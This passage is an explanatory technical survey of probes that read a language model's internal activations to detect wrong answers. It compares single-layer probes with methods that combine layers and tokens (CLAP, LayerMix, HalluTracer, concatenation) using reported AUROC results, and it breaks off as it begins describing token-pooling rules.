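# Combining activations across layers and tokens to detect language-model errors

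## What does an error probe read, and what does it mean to combine layers and tokens?

An error probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. Researchers train the probe without changing the language model. Much of the literature calls wrong answers "hallucinations", often using the term for any factual or reasoning mistake. Probing takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations while writing its answer. People who run the model can use a probe, but people who only receive its text can't, because they don't have access to the activations.

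A mid-sized model produces thousands of activation vectors for a short answer, and an error probe usually reads only one of them. The others may add little, because the vectors contain much of the same information.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of D numbers, called features. The vectors then pass through a stack of L layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a common test model, has 32 layers and 4,096 features. Each layer does two things to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from the tokens before it, and a small neural network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the result. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as in the equations of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

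$$a_\ell = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad m_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_\ell + a_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, and Norm rescales it. The running total is called the residual stream, and a token's vector after one layer is called a hidden state. Stacking all the hidden states of an answer with T tokens gives an L × T × D block of numbers called the activation tensor. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) compares this tensor to an image, with layers and tokens as height and width and features as colour channels.

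A later layer's vector still contains what earlier layers added, except where some layer has cancelled it out. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole answer, while the one at the first token cannot depend on anything that follows.

### Labels and AUROC

Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong. In the free-generation setting, the model writes its own answers and the researchers compare them with a reference. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer before any competing wrong one. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate nearly everywhere, but it rejected correct answers on one dataset, so they used a language model as the judge there. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination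 Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, count an answer as right if its word overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) averages at least 0.7, or if a trained similarity model (BLEURT) scores it above 0.5 against at least one reference. Any such rule mislabels some answers. For example, a correct answer in unusual wording can fall below both thresholds, and the probe then trains on it as an error.

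The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose a probe scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, and random guessing gives 0.5. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100, so a "point" means 0.01.

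AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but the pairs of answers it compares usually come from different questions. A detector can therefore do well just by recognising hard questions. Sharma and colleagues also compute a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on that measure, even if its ordinary AUROC is high.

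In the paired-example setting, the dataset supplies a right and a wrong answer and the model only reads them. Probes score high in this setting. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports scores between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe that Orgad and colleagues recommend scored between 0.69 and 0.96 over ten datasets when they ran it on answers that Mistral-7B had written itself. The datasets also differ, so comparing these scores doesn't show exactly how much easier the paired-example setting is. One plausible reason for a gap is that somebody else wrote the wrong answers (in one of Aiersilan's datasets, GPT-style models did), so a probe could be detecting style. It is unlikely to be relying on answer length. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo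 and Lim (2026) tested length alone on three paired datasets and got an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, compared with about 0.95 for their probe.

### A probe on one hidden state

The simplest probe is logistic regression. It takes a single hidden state $h$, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

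Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimize the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$ over the labelled answers, where $y$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most researchers add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of $w$, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. The probe has D + 1 parameters (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*), which is 4,097 for a model with 4,096 features.

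In the paired-example setting, a more flexible probe performs little better than a linear one. Aiersilan trained both a small neural network and a linear probe on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and their results never differed by more than 0.01. The choice of hidden state matters much more.

### Choosing where to read

The usual starting point in this field is Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics and fed them to two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. For each statement, they recorded the hidden state at the final word in the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last layers. They then trained a separate small neural network on each layer, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. Accuracy depended on the layer. For OPT, the 20th layer was best, with an average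 accuracy of 71%, compared with 64% for the last layer. For Llama 2, the 16th was best, with 83%, compared with 71% for the last.

Later papers call those best layers oracle layers because they turned out best on the evaluation data, and a user could not have known them beforehand. Azaria and Mitchell's own results show the problem. When they tested 245 statements that OPT had generated, the 20th layer was no longer best. Its AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.761 for the 28th layer, and they had no good guess as to why. For future work, they proposed combining several layers and using the activations at every word instead of only the last.

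Orgad and colleagues studied which token to probe. They let four models answer freely on ten datasets, producing sentences like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". A probe on the last token reads the end of that sentence, but only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They call such tokens the exact answer tokens, meaning those that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. They trained a probe for every layer and token and plotted the scores as a heatmap. The scores are high right after the question, fall as the answer proceeds, peak at the exact answer tokens and recover somewhat at the end.

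For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing the last exact answer token instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on a set of math problems. The gain varied by model and dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.81 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, and the base version of Mistral-7B fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on questions about film casts. When the researchers couldn't find the exact answer by matching against the reference answer, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract it, up to five times per response, and dropped questions that yielded no valid extraction. A deployed detector has no reference answer, so it would need a similar extraction step for most open-ended questions.

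The standard way to choose a layer is a sweep, which means training one probe per layer, scoring each on validation data (labelled answers used neither for training nor for the final test), and keeping the best one. Orgad and colleagues do this separately for each token position. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what models retain from their training data, still uses a sweep to pick its probing layer. Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

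The sweep is necessary because nobody has found a layer that works for every model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds the best layer at 9% of the model's depth in GPT-2 Small and at 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. Results can also differ for the same network. Lee and colleagues put the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B at 18 out of 28, while Aiersilan's best layers for the instruction-tuned version range from 19 to 25 on natural-language datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end. In three Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the median best layer was 9, 11 and 7 layers before the last, and this distance varied less than the layer's position as a fraction of total depth. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) looks for statistical criteria that could pick the layer automatically, based on the hypothesis that good layers compress redundant information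 and keep what the task needs.

How much a careless choice of layer or token hurts error detection depends on the setting. In the paired examples of Lee and colleagues, simply taking the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, about one point below the oracle layer's 0.952. There is no similarly reassuring result for token positions in free generation, where Orgad and colleagues saw gaps of 14 and 18 points.

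### The case for combining

A detector that reads many layers and tokens does not need to guess the best location, which is useful if that location varies. To measure how much it varies, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for every layer at six token positions (the first three and last three of each answer) in Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the film-cast questions, the signal is strongest around the middle layers in Llama and Mistral, and in the final layers in Qwen. It is stronger at the end of the answer in Llama and Qwen, and at the beginning in Mistral. Using Mistral's best location, layer 14 at the first token, lowers AUROC by about 7 points in each of the other two models relative to that model's own best location.

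That figure is weaker evidence for combining than it first appears, because the 7-point loss comes from reusing Mistral's location on another model, and a new sweep on that model avoids it. On this dataset, always reading the last token would also have worked reasonably well for all three models, since the last-token probe on Mistral scored 0.749, against 0.756 for the first-token probe.

The rule fails on other data. With Llama on film-review sentiment, a probe on the first token scored 0.936 and one on the last token scored 0.805, perhaps because answers to such questions tend to open with the verdict. A sweep for each dataset also fixes this problem if labelled data from that dataset exist, but it doesn't always find the best token. With Mistral on the film-cast questions, the last-token probe did best on the validation data but slightly worse than the first-token probe on the test set.

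No sweep can correct for variation in where the exact answer appears. It may be the third token of one response and the thirtieth of another, so a probe tied to a fixed position will read the wrong token in at least one of them. This seems the best reason to combine tokens, because a detector that reads all of them could find the informative one without a separate extraction step.

The same argument applies to layers, but more weakly. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Over 10 million tokens, many of these features were active at several layers, but within any single prompt, a much greater proportion were active at only one. A probe that reads one layer could therefore miss features that are active at a neighbouring layer. The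 experiment did not study errors, so it doesn't show whether any of these single-layer features would be useful to an error probe.

### The case against

The main reason for doubt is that each layer only adds to the vector it receives from the residual stream, and often adds little. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. Neighbouring hidden states therefore point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity often close to 1 (0 would mean perpendicular). *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% in several consecutive later layers and treats those layers as largely redundant.

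Cosine similarity between layers can miss the differences an error probe needs. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high values to anisotropy, the tendency of all hidden states in a transformer to point in a narrow range of directions. Even when two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.95, the part of one perpendicular to the other is about 31% as long as either vector (the square root of 1 − 0.95²). The signal a probe needs is small. In the data of Lee and colleagues, the direction separating the average wrong answer from the average right one accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so two layers could be nearly identical overall and still differ along that direction.

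Probe scores are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Aiersilan found that AUROC varies smoothly with depth, with no isolated good layers. Lee and colleagues report that for Qwen2.5-7B on the TruthfulQA dataset, the probes on layers 17 to 21 all score above 0.93, with layer 18 the best. Probes with similar scores can make different mistakes, so an average of these probes could still beat each of them. But there is little room for improvement when the neighbouring probes are already so accurate and so similar.

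The objection to combining tokens is that the last token's hidden state can already draw on every earlier token through attention, so in principle the model has done the combining. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives this as the reason the final answer token is the most common choice, and reports consistent trends across three token positions. But in Orgad and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 a few tokens earlier, so the last token does not keep everything in a form that a linear probe can read. The model may not preserve the error signal from earlier tokens, because the last hidden state mainly has to help predict what comes next.

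### What the combination costs

Reading more hidden states also means fitting more weights. Take a model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per hidden state, and an answer of 96 tokens. A linear probe on one hidden state has 4,096 weights, not counting the offset. Concatenating the hidden states from all 32 layers at one token, which means joining the vectors end to end, raises this to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights. Concatenating the whole grid of 32 layers and 96 tokens raises it to 32 × 96 × 4,096 = 12,582,912.

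Orgad et al. and Bar-Shalom et al. both use about 10,000 training answers for most datasets. A linear probe therefore has less than half a weight per example for the single reading, about 13 for the concatenated layers, and over 1,200 for the grid. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so an unrestricted probe on the full grid could probably memorise its training labels. Azaria and Mitchell tested for memorisation by training their classifier, which read a single hidden state, on shuffled labels. It reached only 62.5% accuracy on its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not simply memorise the shuffled ones.

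The grids are also inconvenient to store. At two bytes per number, the grid for one 96-token answer takes about 25 megabytes, and the grids for 10,000 answers take about 250 gigabytes. In an example from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a single 512-token answer from a 50-layer model takes about 0.2 gigabytes.

Sharma and colleagues note that compressing the activation tensor may discard complementary information, while learning from all of it raises the risk of overfitting. Practical methods therefore compress the tensor and differ mainly in where they do so. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) surveys several early attempts. One group concatenated internal states from all layers at the last input token. Another trained a logistic regression for each layer and a module that weighs all token positions, and got its best results from an ensemble of both. Bar-Shalom and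 colleagues shrink the whole tensor and pass it to an image-style network called ACT-ViT.

Another approach, EigenScore, needs no trained classifier. The model answers the same question several times, and EigenScore measures how far apart the hidden states of those answers are. A wide spread suggests an error. Aiersilan samples ten continuations per prompt, whereas a probe needs a single pass through the model. The table gives the number of linear weights for the example above, before any compression.

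| What the detector combines | Usual method | Linear weights, uncompressed | Needs labelled answers | Needs extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single-position probe) | Logistic regression on one hidden state | 4,096 | Yes | No |
| Layers, at one token | Concatenation, or score averaging over one probe per layer | 131,072 | Yes | No |
| Tokens, at one layer | Pooling by mean, maximum or learned weights | 393,216 | Yes | No |
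| The whole layer-by-token grid | A network that takes the shrunken activation tensor | 12,582,912 | Yes | No |
| Several sampled answers | EigenScore | None | Only to set a threshold | Yes |

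## Does combining several layers beat the best single layer?

Combining layers usually scores a little higher than the best single layer. In most published tests that use activations from one token, the gain over a well-chosen layer is about one AUROC point or less, though two papers report gains of up to five points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from statements and answers taken from a dataset. When the model writes its own answers, the tests so far show no clear gain, partly because few papers have made that comparison.

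### Four ways to combine layers

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the chosen token. The parameter counts below assume 32 layers with 4,096 features each, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters.

Concatenation fits one linear probe to the joined vectors of all the layers:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b\Big)$$

Each layer has its own weight vector $w_\ell$, and training fits all of them at once, which makes 131,073 parameters.

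A learned weighted sum blends the layers into one vector and then applies an ordinary probe:

$$\bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b)$$

The $a_\ell$ are trained numbers, one per layer, and the middle formula (a softmax) turns them into positive weights that sum to one. This adds only 32 parameters to a single-layer probe, for a total of 4,129. But all layers share the direction $w$, so the method suits a signal that points the same way in every layer.

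Score averaging trains a separate probe on each layer in a chosen set $S$ of $K$ layers and averages the outputs:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell \in S} \sigma(w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Five layers need 20,485 parameters, but no training run fits more than 4,097 of them together.

Attention across layers is also a weighted sum, except that the weights change from answer to answer. The simplest version shrinks each hidden state with a trained matrix $P$ and compares the result with a trained query vector $q$:

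$$u_\ell = P h_\ell, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{q^\top u_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top u_k}}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(v^\top \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell u_\ell + b\Big)$$

If $P$ reduces 4,096 features to 128, it has 524,288 weights, and everything else adds 257.

Of the first three methods, concatenation can represent any probe that the other two can. A weighted sum is a concatenation probe with $w_\ell = \alpha_\ell w$. Score averaging is a concatenation probe with each layer's weights divided by $K$, provided that the raw scores are averaged before the sigmoid. So when concatenation does worse than either, the cause must be how its weights were fitted.

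### How much averaging can gain

Averaging helps when the probes make different mistakes. Suppose that a probe's scores for wrong and right answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and let $r$ be the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, use the standard relation between this ratio and AUROC, in which $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

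$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Now take $K$ equally good probes whose scores have correlation $\rho$ with one another among answers of the same kind, right or wrong. Averaging them leaves the distance between the centres unchanged and narrows the curves, so that

$$r_{\text{avg}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

Five probes that each score 0.90 would together reach 0.951 if the correlation between them were 0.5, but only 0.909 if it were 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of probes would reach only 0.912. Probes on neighbouring layers should be highly correlated, because each layer mostly passes on the vector it received. Probes on distant layers should be less correlated, but they are often worse, and including a weak probe can lower the combined score.

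### CLAP: attention across layers

Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP) is a detector that treats the stack of layers as if it were a sentence. Its designers, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, expected the useful layers to differ between tasks. It works in five steps:

1. It records the hidden state after every layer while the model produces the last token of its answer, the end-of-sequence token. For Llama-7B, this gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
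2. One trained matrix, shared by all layers, projects each vector down to 128 numbers.
3. The short vectors form a sequence in layer order, and a trained summary vector (a "CLS token") goes in front.
4. The sequence passes through a small transformer encoder with one or two layers. Every vector can draw on every other through attention, so the summary vector can collect information from different layers for different answers.
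5. A linear classifier reads the summary position and outputs the probability of an error.

All the parts train together on labelled answers. An earlier detector, surveyed in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, also passed the joined states of all layers to a convolutional network or a transformer layer.

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP in the free-generation setting, using five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). A StrategyQA answer counted as right if its final yes or no matched the reference, and an answer in the other two datasets if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) passed 0.3.

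The main table compares CLAP with a linear and a non-linear probe on the last layer, a linear probe on the best attention head, and the entropy of the model's output probabilities. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, and the researchers picked the best one on validation data. On greedy answers, where the model always takes its most likely next token, CLAP beat the better of the two last-layer probes for all five models, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. However, the attention-head probe scored 0.8 points higher than CLAP on Gemma-2B, and entropy scored 1.6 points higher than CLAP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

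CLAP benefited more from extra training data than the last-layer probes did. The researchers sampled eight or ten more answers to each question at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, and added them to the training set. On sampled test answers, CLAP then tied with the better last-layer probe on one model and led by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the other four.

The last layer is a weak baseline, however. On Lee and colleagues' paired examples, using the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by 3.4 points, and Azaria and Mitchell also found the last layer well behind the best. Those results come from other models and data, but a well-chosen single layer could plausibly eliminate a lead of 1.6 points. Suresh and colleagues report a comparison between CLAP and a probe that reads one token at a layer chosen on validation data, but only for topics absent from the training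 data.

The paper's own ablation on Llama-7B also raises doubts about the attention step. It kept the projection, removed the encoder and summary vector, and gave the concatenated short vectors directly to a linear classifier. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100 and includes the last-layer probe from the paper's detailed results for comparison.

| Probe on Llama-7B | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
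|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, linear | about 4,000 | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| Largest value of each feature over all layers | about 4,000 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
| Projection to 128 features, then concatenation | 528,000 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Projection to 256 features, then concatenation | 1 million | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| Projection to 512 features, then concatenation | 2.1 million | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| Full-width features, then concatenation | 16.9 million | 83.1 | 87.1 |
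| CLAP, one encoder layer | 862,000 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 1.1 million | 82.0 | 86.6 |

Every version of concatenation beats CLAP on both datasets, and the smallest has half as many parameters as the two-layer CLAP. On TriviaQA, concatenation leads CLAP by 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is more than the variation between training runs, and CLAP only matches the linear probe on the last layer. On Natural Questions, the lead is at most half a point, which is close to the variation between runs. The argument for using attention therefore depends on how CLAP performs on unfamiliar data.

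Concatenation scores about one point higher than the last layer on answers the model wrote itself, and making the projection 32 times wider adds almost nothing. The table doesn't include a probe on layer 16 or 20 alone, which might have gained as much.

### LayerMix: averaging the five best layers

Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which averages the probabilities from five single-layer probes, with equal rather than learned weights and no attention. They choose the layers by five-fold cross-validation. For each layer, they split the training data into five parts, train a logistic regression on four, measure its AUROC on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. They keep the five layers with the highest average AUROC and train a new probe on each with all the training data. With 5,000 examples, ranking the layers takes about 30 seconds on one GPU, and training the final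 probes takes about 5 more.

LayerMix was compared with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test data were TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
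| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |

LayerMix beats the oracle layer by 0.002, a small difference that is statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Across a larger set of 25 models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix equalled or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 cases. Under the formula above, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 with five equally good layers would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their scores. This estimate is rough because the five layers are not equally good, but it is consistent with neighbouring layers repeating one another.

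Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small and say LayerMix's main benefit is that it needs no oracle. That is an advantage, but it comes from the cross-validated ranking, not from combining layers. After the ranking, a user could keep only the top-ranked layer and train one probe instead of five.

The fairest comparison is therefore with a single layer chosen by cross-validation. An appendix table varies the number of layers chosen this way, and its one-layer row has a mean of 0.952. That row is also labelled "oracle", and its scores match the oracle's on every dataset. Either cross-validation found the best layer (or one just as good) each time, or the researchers reused the oracle result instead of running a separate test. In either case, the cross-validated layer could hardly do better than the oracle, so LayerMix probably leads it by at least 0.2 points. The lead is unlikely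 to be much larger when the layers next to the best one score nearly as well.

The same appendix table lists 0.952 for three layers, 0.953 for seven and 0.952 for ten. Five layers did best of the values tried, but the margin is small enough that it may be partly due to chance.

Averaging every layer scores a mean of 0.8 points below the oracle, but the results vary by dataset. It is the best method in the table on FaithDial, but does worse than reading only the middle layer on TruthfulQA. Choosing which layers to average seems to guard against poor results on datasets like TruthfulQA.

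Lee and colleagues concatenated the layers at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the model's depth and got an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer alone. The concatenated vector includes the middle layer, so the drop must come from the fitting. The drop is surprisingly large for only three layers, and neither the CLAP ablation nor the comparison of twelve models below shows anything similar, so this one result doesn't establish that concatenation always hurts.

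CLAP's low score comes from the paired-example setting, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is outside its intended use of judging answers the model has just generated. They also used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for LayerMix, their own method, so CLAP was trained on about 67% of the data in each round and LayerMix on 80%. The results show that simple averaging works better than CLAP on supplied answers, but not which works better on generated ones.

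### Concatenation across twelve models

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested concatenation more broadly, as part of a comparison of 22 detectors. On twelve models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, it compared a probe on concatenated upper layers with a logistic regression on one layer chosen by cross-validation, which is the right kind of baseline. The concatenated probe averaged 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.706 for the single layer, and 0.883 on the question-answering dataset HaluBench, compared with 0.879.

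Most of the TruthfulQA gain comes from Qwen3-32B, which rose from 0.706 to 0.817. Without it, the average gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.3. This was also the only case in which the researchers had to re-extract the hidden states, because the first attempt produced invalid numbers. Concatenation did better on eight of the twelve models and worse on four, including a drop of 6 points on Qwen2.5-72B.

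The two probes also differ in the tokens they use. The concatenated probe averages the hidden states of the whole response, while the single-layer probe uses only the last token, so a small gain could come from the extra layers or the extra tokens.

In another experiment in the same paper, the result depends on which single-layer detector is used as the baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a detector built on the differences between four layers of Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 0.729 on TruthfulQA and 0.915 on HaluBench, while the best version restricted to one layer scored 0.718 and 0.898. They conclude that the four layers hold complementary information. But the ordinary single-layer probe in their main results scored 0.751 and 0.911 on the same model, which is better than the four-layer detector on TruthfulQA and 0.004 worse on HaluBench.

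The answers in HaluBench were probably not written by the models being tested, because all twelve models received the same 500 examples, 250 right and 250 wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a live-generation dataset, meaning that a model wrote the answers freely, but for this purpose it is closer to the paired-example setting.

### Larger gains from averaging every layer

The strongest detailed evidence for combining layers comes from Guo and colleagues. Their detector, HalluTracer, takes an unweighted average of one score from every layer, using the raw scores before the sigmoid. To get each layer's score, it fits a logistic regression to every attention head and keeps the head that best separates the training examples. It repeats this on random resamples of the training data to make the result more stable.

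They tested six models on three sets of statements already labelled true or false, which makes 18 combinations. The rival was the single layer that looked best on the training data. Averaging all layers won every time, raising the mean AUROC from 87.5 to 89.7. The gain depended heavily on the dataset:

- On TrueFalse, the statements from Azaria and Mitchell's work, it was 0.6 to 1.0 points.
- On HaluEval2, it was 1.2 to 2.2 points.
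- On HELM, it was 3.2 to 5.2 points.

In the nine combinations tested with different numbers of layers, performance improved as the number of evenly spaced layers increased from two to four to eight, and averaging all layers did at least as well as using eight. Averaging all layers also worked better than averaging only those in either half of the network.

This seems to conflict with LayerMix, where averaging all the layers did worse than using the best one. A likely reason is that each layer in this test is represented by a single attention head, which has 128 features in Llama-2-7B, while the full hidden state has 4,096. One head leaves out most of what the layer contains, and averaging 32 layers brings in 32 different heads. Lee and colleagues gave each probe the whole hidden state, so the other layers had less to add. Guo and colleagues did try whole hidden states in the averaged detector,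 which raised its score on HELM by a further 1.8 to 2.3 points for five models. But all 18 comparisons with a single layer use heads, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain against a single layer's full hidden state.

The single layer may also have done worse because of how they chose it. They ranked the layers on the same data they used to train the probes, and with Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, a different layer ranked first in each of the five folds. Cross-validation might have found a better layer. But the selection method can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also won by 3.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, where layer 13 ranked first in every fold.

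*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports gains of a similar size. Its detector combines several layers and looks for signs of instability in the model's hidden states. On every model, it beat the best of the single-layer probes trained at various depths by 1.8 to 4.8 points. The researchers attribute the gain to differences between layers, with early layers handling syntax, middle layers handling facts and late layers preparing the output. The gain fits this explanation but supports it only weakly, because it would also appear if averaging only smoothed out noise in the individual readings.

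### Learned weights add little

If some layers are better than others, a detector ought to gain by giving them more weight. Guo and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the layers' scores fixed and changing only the weights. Let $d$ be the list of gaps between the average score of false and true statements, one per layer, and $\Sigma$ the table of variances and covariances of those scores. The weights that separate the two groups best, relative to the spread, are those of Fisher's linear discriminant:

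$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

This formula gives more weight to layers with a large gap and less to layers that repeat one another. On the test data, it did no better than equal weights. The mean AUROC was 89.6 with Fisher's weights and 89.7 with equal weights, and the two never differed by more than 0.72 points.

There are two reasons for this. First, weighting the layers can add little, because in these data most of the information about truth in the differences between layers overlaps with what the plain average already captures. Second, the weights are computed from an estimate of $\Sigma$, which has 528 separate entries for 32 layers, and errors in those entries carry over to the weights. When Guo and colleagues re-estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, Fisher's method fell below the plain average in all 18 combinations, by between 0.2 and 9.2 points. Pulling the estimated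 covariances towards a simpler pattern brought it back to within 0.6 points of the plain average, even when they chose the correction strength that did best on the test data.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, in which a model must decide whether to answer or abstain. The researchers trained weights for five layers in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the weighted layers gave AUROCs of 0.835, 0.890 and 0.952, compared with 0.836, 0.891 and 0.952 for one layer alone.

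### Answers the model wrote itself

There is little evidence from the free-generation setting. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a learned weighted sum of all 32 layers for flagging individual wrong tokens in the outputs of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is harder than judging a whole answer. The weighted sum scored lower than the best single layer. With a recurrent network that reads the tokens in both directions, the weighted sum scored 0.562 and the best single layer scored 0.590. Without the recurrent network, the weighted sum scored 0.518 with a feed-forward network, and the best single layer scored 0.527 with a linear probe.

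That comparison favours the single layer, because the researchers chose it on the test set. The learned weights are better evidence. The largest was 0.032, and 32 equal weights would each be 0.031, so training barely favoured any layer. The researchers take this to mean that no layer or combination is informative. But every score was so close to 0.5 that the experiment provides little evidence about whether combining layers helps when there is a clear signal.

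Suresh and colleagues provide a cleaner test in an appendix, though only for Gemma-2B on TriviaQA. They trained separate probes at two points in every layer, each reading 20 tokens, and then trained an ensemble on all the probes' outputs. The single probe that did best on validation data scored 77.7, the ensemble 77.3, and CLAP, which reads one token, 76.3. The single probe's score varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so one layer chosen on validation data did about as well as all the layers together.

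HalluTracer also has one free-generation test, in which six models answered the TruthfulQA questions and GPT-5.4 marked the answers. HalluTracer reads the last token of the prompt, so it predicts an error before the model writes anything. Its AUROC was between 71 and 81, and it beat all five other detectors on five of the six models. The closest of these detectors learns how to combine layers, and HalluTracer scored between 0.3 points below it and 3.6 points above it. This suggests that plain averaging is at least as good as a learned combination on a model's own answers. The test did not include a single-layer version of HalluTracer, so it doesn't show whether the averaging was necessary.

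## Does a probe gain by learning which tokens to weigh?

A probe that learns token weights usually does about as well as the best fixed rule, and sometimes worse. The choice between fixed rules can matter more. On answers supplied by a dataset, reading the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens. On long answers that models wrote, reading all tokens beat reading one fixed position, and the best method kept only the highest token score. The largest reported gain for learned weights, 23 AUROC points, comes from probes that read the question and predict an error before the model answers.

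### Fixed pooling rules

Take the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ of an answer's T tokens at one layer. A linear probe gives each token a score $s_t = w^\top h_t$, and a pooling rule turns the T scores into one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, define the usual rules as follows:

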